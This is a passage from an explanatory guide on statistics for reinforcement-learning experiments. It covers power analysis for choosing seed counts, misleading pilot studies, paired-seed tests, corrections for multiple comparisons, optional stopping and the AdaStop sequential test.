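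Agarwal and colleagues' finding that 5 to 10 runs per game are enough came from a different test, which checked one interval at a time, for one algorithm, with fixed human scores as the reference. Jordan and colleagues needed eight intervals to be right together, so they set the error rate of each interval at 5% divided by 112, the number of algorithm-task pairs. If the aggregates were close to normal, intervals that strict should fail less than 1% of the time, even with ten runs. The failures therefore probably come from the scores themselves, through rare bad runs or a few dominant tasks. The normalisation may also contribute, because it divides by the difference between another algorithm's average score and the minimum score, which can be close to zero.

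Their figures for identifying the best algorithm overstate how many runs a simpler comparison needs. They declared two algorithms different only if their separate intervals did not overlap. With intervals this strict, two means with equal standard errors have to differ by about 7.0 times that standard error, compared with 2.8 times for a single planned 95% interval for the difference. Their criterion therefore requires about six times as many runs as comparing two algorithms chosen in advance. It suits ranking eight algorithms and naming a winner, and their warning is convincing for that kind of claim.

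The amount of computation needed also depends on the tasks. Jordan and colleagues expected benchmarks to need more computation as environments grew more complex, and Agarwal and colleagues likewise doubted that more computing power would solve the problem. Faster simulators have eased the problem for some tasks. *CRAX*, which simulates robots on a graphics processor, trains agents up to 200 times faster than comparable benchmarks that run on ordinary processors. A speedup of that size would more than offset the 20- to 50-fold increase in computation that Jordan and colleagues calculate for reliable intervals, though researchers can also use it to run more tasks or do more tuning.

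Jordan and colleagues recommend using benchmarks alongside experiments that test how an algorithm works. Of 144 non-theoretical reinforcement-learning papers from the 2022 NeurIPS conference, they found that 91% compared algorithms on benchmarks, while only 35% included experiments on how an algorithm works. In their example, they tested whether exploration methods improve an agent's decisions everywhere in a small grid world or only in the places it often visits. Starting episodes in rarely visited places improved decisions across more of the grid. Castro also supports this kind of research. Such experiments still need repeated runs (the grid-world experiment used 100 per method), but researchers can choose questions they can answer with a small, fast task.

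## How many seeds to run, and when to stop

Every extra seed requires a full training run on every task, so it helps to know in advance how many seeds it takes to support a claim. A *power analysis* calculates this number from the smallest difference worth detecting and the spread of the scores.

### The power formula

A two-sided test of two means at the 5% level rejects when the observed difference exceeds about 1.96 standard errors. To do so in 80% of experiments, the true difference Δ must lie a further 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold, so Δ has to equal 2.80 standard errors. With n runs per algorithm, the standard error is √((σ_A² + σ_B²)/n). Solving for n gives

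n = (1.96 + 0.84)² (σ_A² + σ_B²)/Δ² = 7.85 (σ_A² + σ_B²)/Δ²,

or 15.7/ε², where ε is the relative effect size. The t-test needs one or two runs more, because it has to estimate the spread.

On the invented data, the variances are 17 for A and 1,323 for B. Detecting a true gap of 6 points would take 7.85 × 1,340/36, or about 292 runs per algorithm. A gap of 15 points would take about 47. Halving the gap quadruples the number of runs needed. With 80% power, our ten runs per algorithm would detect only gaps of about 36 points or more.

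Colas and colleagues recommend about 100 seeds for a relative effect size of 0.5, 20 for 1 and 5 to 10 for 2. These figures come from a coarse grid of simulated sample sizes, so the true requirements are somewhat lower:

| Relative effect size | Recommended seeds | Seeds by calculation | Power of Welch's test in the simulation (normal scores) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 100 | 64 | 69% with 50, 94% with 100 |
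| 1 | about 20 | 17 | 55% with 10, 86% with 20 |
| 2 | 5 to 10 | 6 | 77% with 5, 99% with 10 |

For SAC against TD3, whose means differ by 0.93 pooled standard deviations, the formula gives about 19 seeds. That fits the corrected reading of the mislabeled table better than the guide's figure of 10 to 15 does. Colas and colleagues write that five seeds would be enough only if the effect were three to four times larger. Their simulations suggest that an effect about twice as large would be enough, since Welch's test had 75% power with five runs when they set the effect to 2 on the SAC and TD3 scores.

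### What non-normal scores change

The formula uses only the variances, so the shape of the distribution matters little to a test on means once the spread is known. It matters far more to a rank test. With 20 runs per algorithm and a relative effect size of 1, the simulations gave these powers:

| Score distributions | Welch's test | Mann-Whitney test |
|---|---|---|
| Two normal | 86% | 86% |
| Two log-normal, equal spread | 86% | 98% |
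| Two bimodal, equal spread | 87% | 81% |
| Normal, and bimodal with double the spread | 86% | 53% |
| Log-normal, and bimodal with double the spread | 85% | 30% |

In the last case, the Mann-Whitney test needed about 100 runs to exceed 80% power, so a seed count chosen for one test can't be assumed to be enough for another.

Rare failures, which none of these distributions has, increase the number of runs needed mainly by raising the standard deviation. Suppose a change to algorithm B lowers its failure rate from 30% to 10% without changing the scores of its successful runs. The mean rises by 15 points, an improvement most users would welcome, but detecting it takes about 59 runs of each version. Comparing success rates instead takes just as many, because the variance of a yes/no outcome is p(1 − p) and the formula gives 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.09)/0.2² ≈ 59.

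### Why a small pilot misleads

Researchers usually get the standard deviations from a *pilot study*, a few preliminary runs. Colas and colleagues (2018) used the five-run comparison of two DDPG variants from the bootstrap section as a pilot. From its standard deviations of 1,341 and 990, they calculated that ten runs would give 81% power to detect the observed gap of 1,382 with a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one direction. A two-sided test would have about 69% power with ten runs and would need 13 to reach 80%.

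If a pilot study underestimates the spread, the researcher will plan too few runs. For two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and means 0.9 apart, a one-sided test needs 17 runs per algorithm. If the pilot's estimate of the standard deviation is 0.6, the researcher plans only 7, and the real power is about 48%. Five normally distributed runs of one algorithm give an estimate of 0.6 or lower about 16% of the time. Pooling the estimates from five runs of each algorithm reduces this to about 6%, but the pilot is still more likely than not to underestimate the spread to some degree.

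Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20 pilot runs, and more final runs than the power calculation gives. Few groups have enough compute to run a pilot that large for each comparison, so scores from earlier papers are often the better source for estimating variation between seeds.

The seed count is more uncertain than the standard deviation, because the formula squares the standard deviation. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), a study of speech models, estimates spreads from six runs and calls the resulting seed counts "accurate only to an order of magnitude". One of its entries is 94 seeds, which it says to read as "more than anyone will train". An order of magnitude is about right, since with six normal scores the 95% interval for the variance runs from 0.4 to 6 times the estimate.

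Rare failures make a pilot much less reliable. Algorithm C from the t-test section fails in 5% of its runs and has a true standard deviation of about 16.5, but most five-run pilots contain no failure and give a standard deviation of about 2. A researcher relying on such a pilot would plan three or four runs of each algorithm to detect a 5-point gap between two algorithms like C, when about 170 runs of each are needed.

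The difference observed in a pilot is also a poor choice for Δ. In the DDPG example, the observed difference was 1,382 with a standard error of about 745, so the true difference could plausibly have been half as large, and detecting it would have required four times as many runs. It is safer to set Δ to the smallest improvement that would matter to a user.

### Estimating error rates from one's own runs

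The t-test section showed how to estimate a test's false positive rate by resampling earlier runs. A small change to that procedure estimates power without the formula:

1. Shift the scores of one algorithm so that the two means differ by Δ.
2. Draw n runs at random from each pool and apply the planned test.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times or more. The share of rejections is the power for that n.
4. Increase n until the power reaches 80%.

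Using its runs of SAC and TD3, the 2019 guide found that with 50 runs per algorithm and a relative effect size of 0.5, the Mann-Whitney test had 86% power and Welch's test had 72%. Someone planning from the results for normal scores would have expected about 68% for both tests.

Shifting every score by the same amount is a simplification, since a better algorithm might instead fail less often. To simulate that, the researcher can replace some failed runs in one pool with successful ones.

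### Seed counts from 2026

*CRAX* reports how confidence intervals narrowed as seeds were added, using 20 runs of each of eight methods on eight tasks. Averaged over tasks, the half-width of the 95% interval was about 90% of the mean with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. With ten seeds, it was about 5% on the two easiest tasks and 30% on the three hardest, where agents occasionally failed to learn. On two tasks, the interval from three seeds was narrower than the one from 20, because the first three runs happened to have similar scores.

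According to the paper, seeds beyond the fifth add little on most tasks. This seems too optimistic for ranking methods. If two means each have an interval of ±22%, the interval for their difference is about ±31%, so five seeds can distinguish only methods that differ by roughly a third or more.

The required number also depends on what the score measures, as these estimates show:

| Experiment | Difference to detect | Seeds per algorithm |
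|---|---|---|
| Grid world, final success rate | 20, 10 or 5 points | 3, 11 or 43 |
| Grid world, share of runs that "acquire" the task | 20, 10 or 5 points | 24, 93 or 369 |
| Reinforcement learning of language models, accuracy | 5, 3 or 2 points | 16, 44 or 99 |

The grid-world figures come from Reveron-Fonseca's comparison of agents with and without memory. The 93 seeds needed for the yes/no verdict are a favourable case, because the agent without memory never learned the task and so contributed no variance. If the agents had learned it in 50% and 60% of runs, detecting the difference would have taken about 385 seeds.

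Seed counts for two measures are comparable only if Δ represents the same improvement on both. The area under the learning curve would need even fewer seeds to detect a 10-point gap, only three, but the two agents differed by just 6 points on that measure, compared with 25 on final success. By the same formula, detecting those observed gaps would take six seeds using the area and two using final success.

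The language-model figures come from Verma's *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), quoted earlier by its subtitle, *What Broke & Why*. Verma assumes a standard deviation of 5 points between seeds. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found a similar spread, about 4.4 points, when fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter model, which was larger than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe that the study tested.

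*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) estimates its smallest detectable effect at about 3 points, after adding the variance between two runs of its control. But two runs give very little information about variance. Even if scores are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from less than half the estimate to about thirty times it. Setting a minimum effect is sensible, but 3 points might be far too low.

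Reducing the spread of scores can take less compute than adding seeds. Verma reports that one configuration, with the model's weights compressed to four bits, had about a third of the usual standard deviation, which cut the requirement from 56 seeds to six or seven. The requirement falls that far only if both methods being compared have the lower spread, because the formula adds their variances.

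### Pairing runs by seed

Some researchers train both algorithms on the same list of seeds and analyse the difference within each pair. The variance of such a difference is

σ_d² = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B,

where ρ is the correlation between the scores of A and B on the same seed. The number of pairs needed is 7.85 σ_d²/Δ². If the two spreads are equal and ρ is 0.5, pairing halves the number of seeds. If ρ is zero, it saves nothing.

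Besides the paired t-test, which is a t-test on the differences, two tests are common. The *sign-flip test* is the paired version of the permutation test. If the algorithms are equivalent, each difference was equally likely to have the opposite sign. The test goes through all 2ⁿ combinations of signs for the n differences, and the p-value is the share of combinations that give a mean at least as far from zero as the observed one. The *Wilcoxon signed-rank test* ranks the differences by absolute size, then compares the rank sum of the positive differences with that of the negative ones. Its null hypothesis is that the differences are symmetric around zero.

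With n pairs of seeds, the smallest p-value either test can give is 2/2ⁿ. For five pairs that is 0.063, so neither test can reach the 5% level even if A wins on every seed. For six pairs it is 0.031. In one of Reveron-Fonseca's comparisons, erasing the agent's memory at every step lowered its success on all 20 seeds, and the sign-flip test gave the minimum p-value of 2/2²⁰, or about 0.000002.

Unlike the Mann-Whitney test, the signed-rank test takes the size of a loss into account. Suppose each of A's ten invented runs shared a seed with one of B's. However we pair them, B wins seven pairs by 5 to 28 points and loses three by 49 to 68. The three losses therefore take the top three ranks, which add up to 27, and the seven wins take the rest, which add up to 28. These sums are nearly equal, so the p-value is 1, compared with 0.14 from the Mann-Whitney test on the same scores. The sign-flip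 test on the mean gives about 0.6, close to Welch's result.

Pairing runs by seed gave little or no benefit in the grid world. The two agents' scores had standard deviations of 8.7 and 8.2 points. If the runs were independent, the differences would have a standard deviation of 12.0, and the reported interval for the paired gap implies about 12.1. The correlation was therefore close to zero, even though repeating a seed reproduced the weights exactly. The two agents had different networks, so the same seed gave them different initial weights, and they soon collected different experience. Random rounding on GPUs would weaken any correlation further.

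Colas and colleagues treat runs as unpaired, which seems the better default for comparing different algorithms. Pairing is more promising when the seed determines something that affects both algorithms in the same way, such as a randomly generated training environment. Trying it does no harm, since a researcher can estimate ρ, the correlation between paired scores, from the first runs. However, the researcher should choose the test before comparing the algorithms.

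Testing both agents on the same 64 grid-world maps had a clearer benefit, because some maps were harder for every agent and sharing them cancelled that effect. Estimating the gap between the agents' scores to within 5 points took 21 seeds on those maps. A claim about new maps would take 178 seeds, and adding maps would be more effective than adding seeds.

### Several comparisons at once

Comparing five algorithms in all possible pairs takes ten tests. If all five are equivalent and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Statisticians call this the *family-wise error rate*.

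The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons, which keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5% whether or not the tests are independent. With ten comparisons, each p-value must be below 0.5% to be significant. With five runs per algorithm, the smallest p-value a Mann-Whitney test can give is 0.8%, so no result can be significant. With six runs each, the minimum is 0.2%. For a test on means, moving from 5% to 0.5% requires about 70% more seeds for the same power.

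*Holm's correction* gives the same protection as Bonferroni's and never rejects less often, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni's. It compares the smallest of m p-values with 5%/m, the next smallest with 5%/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first that is too large. Both corrections use the same threshold for the smallest p-value. A researcher who only wants to know whether a new algorithm beats each of four baselines needs four comparisons instead of ten, and five runs can then be enough to reach significance.

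Reveron-Fonseca planned three main comparisons and ran only two, but corrected the p-values for all three. One comparison showed an advantage of 3.3 points, with a corrected p-value of 0.041. The plan had required an advantage of at least 15 points, so the paper reports the hypothesis as unsupported. Setting a minimum effect in advance prevents researchers from treating a trivial difference as a finding because a large experiment made it statistically significant.

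Testing at every point of a learning curve raises the same problem. Colas and colleagues suggest fixing a rule beforehand, for example that algorithm A is better if more than 50 of 100 evaluation points show a significant difference. If the algorithms are equivalent and each point is tested at level α, the expected number of false positives is 100α. The chance of getting 50 or more is at most 100α/50, or 2α, however strongly the points are correlated, so testing each point at 2.5% keeps the overall false-positive rate below 5%.

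### Adding seeds until the result is significant

Suppose a researcher trains five seeds per algorithm, gets p = 0.10, and adds five more to see whether the difference "becomes significant". If it would have been announced at once had the first p-value been below 0.05, the researcher has given chance two opportunities to produce a false positive. This is *optional stopping*. For two equivalent algorithms with normal scores and a known spread, the false positive rate grows with the number of equally spaced looks at the data:

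| Looks at the 5% level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 5% | 8% | 11% | 14% | 19% | 25% |

The false-positive rate grows more slowly with repeated testing than with independent tests, because successive tests share most of their data. But it still approaches 100%, so a researcher who kept adding seeds and retesting would eventually find a significant difference between two sets of runs of the same algorithm.

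Testing repeatedly as seeds are added raises the false-positive rate. A researcher can avoid this by fixing the number of seeds in advance, or by using a pilot only for planning and running the final test on fresh seeds. Another option is to schedule the repeated tests in advance and use a stricter significance level for each. With five tests, a level of about 1.6% at each keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%.

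Adding runs until a confidence interval is narrow enough is less dangerous, at least for normal scores, where the sample spread is unrelated to the sample mean. The workflow Patterson and colleagues recommend includes deciding whether more runs are necessary. When failures are rare, though, the interval may be narrow only because no run has failed yet, and stopping then selects samples that make the algorithm look too good. The two *CRAX* tasks with deceptively narrow three-seed intervals illustrate this risk.

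### AdaStop

AdaStop, the sequential test by Mathieu and colleagues, lets a researcher look at the results after every batch and stop early while keeping the error rate under control. The user chooses a batch size N, a maximum number of batches K and an overall level α. For two algorithms, it works as follows:

1. Train each algorithm on N new seeds.
2. Add up all the scores so far for each algorithm and take the absolute difference between the two sums.
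3. Reshuffle the algorithm labels within each batch and recompute the difference, using every possible reshuffle or, if there are too many, a random 10,000 together with the original labelling.
4. Set a boundary that at most a share α/K of the reshuffles exceed now without having exceeded a boundary at an earlier look.
5. If the observed difference is above the boundary, stop and report that the algorithms differ. Otherwise return to step 1, unless K batches are complete.

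Each look uses at most α/K of the permitted error, so K looks use at most α. With N = 5, K = 5 and α = 5%, the first look can use at most 1%. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, ignoring which group is called A, and 1% of 126 is 1.26. Only the most extreme split can therefore lead to a rejection, so every run of one algorithm must beat every run of the other. Very small batches can make it impossible to stop at the first look, as with N = 2 and K = 2, where there are only three splits.

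To compare more than two algorithms, AdaStop uses a *step-down* procedure. It finds the largest observed difference among all the comparisons and sets the boundary from the largest difference in each reshuffle. If the largest observed difference exceeds the boundary, AdaStop rejects that comparison's null hypothesis, removes the comparison, and recalculates the boundary for the rest. This keeps the family-wise error rate at or below α when the null hypotheses are that score distributions are identical, and it usually has more power than Bonferroni's correction. Because AdaStop doesn't divide the differences by their standard errors, one pair of highly variable algorithms can raise the boundary and delay detecting a small but consistent difference elsewhere.

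Mathieu and colleagues tested AdaStop on the SAC and TD3 scores that Colas and colleagues released. With batches of four and at most 20 runs per algorithm, AdaStop detected the difference in 82% of experiments and used 12 runs on average. A permutation test with a fixed number of runs would need about 18 for the same power, so stopping early saved roughly a third of the computation. Larger limits gave more power but required more runs. With batches of eight and at most 48 runs, AdaStop had 96% power and used 17 runs on average.

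AdaStop also compared four standard algorithms on five MuJoCo tasks, in batches of five runs with a limit of 30. On HalfCheetah, five runs were enough to decide every comparison involving SAC. On Hopper, ten runs were enough to rank SAC above DDPG and TRPO, but SAC and PPO remained indistinguishable after all 30. The comparisons that used the whole budget were those in which AdaStop found no difference. An optional rule for giving up early reduced one task to ten runs per algorithm, but its error rate has no theoretical guarantee yet.

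Mathieu and colleagues also simulated score distributions that had equal means but were otherwise different, a case the finite-sample guarantee doesn't cover. With batches of five and up to 25 runs, comparing a normal distribution with a bimodal one produced a false-positive rate of up to 9.5%. The rate reached about 20% when 10% of one algorithm's runs were much better than the rest. They consider this acceptable for such a difficult case, and recommend setting the maximum number of runs per algorithm to at least 30.

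A higher limit doesn't help if the test stops after the first batch. As with Welch's test, there is a 17% chance that B's first five runs contain no failure and all beat A's. AdaStop then stops in favour of B, although A has the higher mean. A first batch of ten would reduce this chance to about 3%. When failures are possible, the first batch should be large enough to include some, even though this saves fewer runs.
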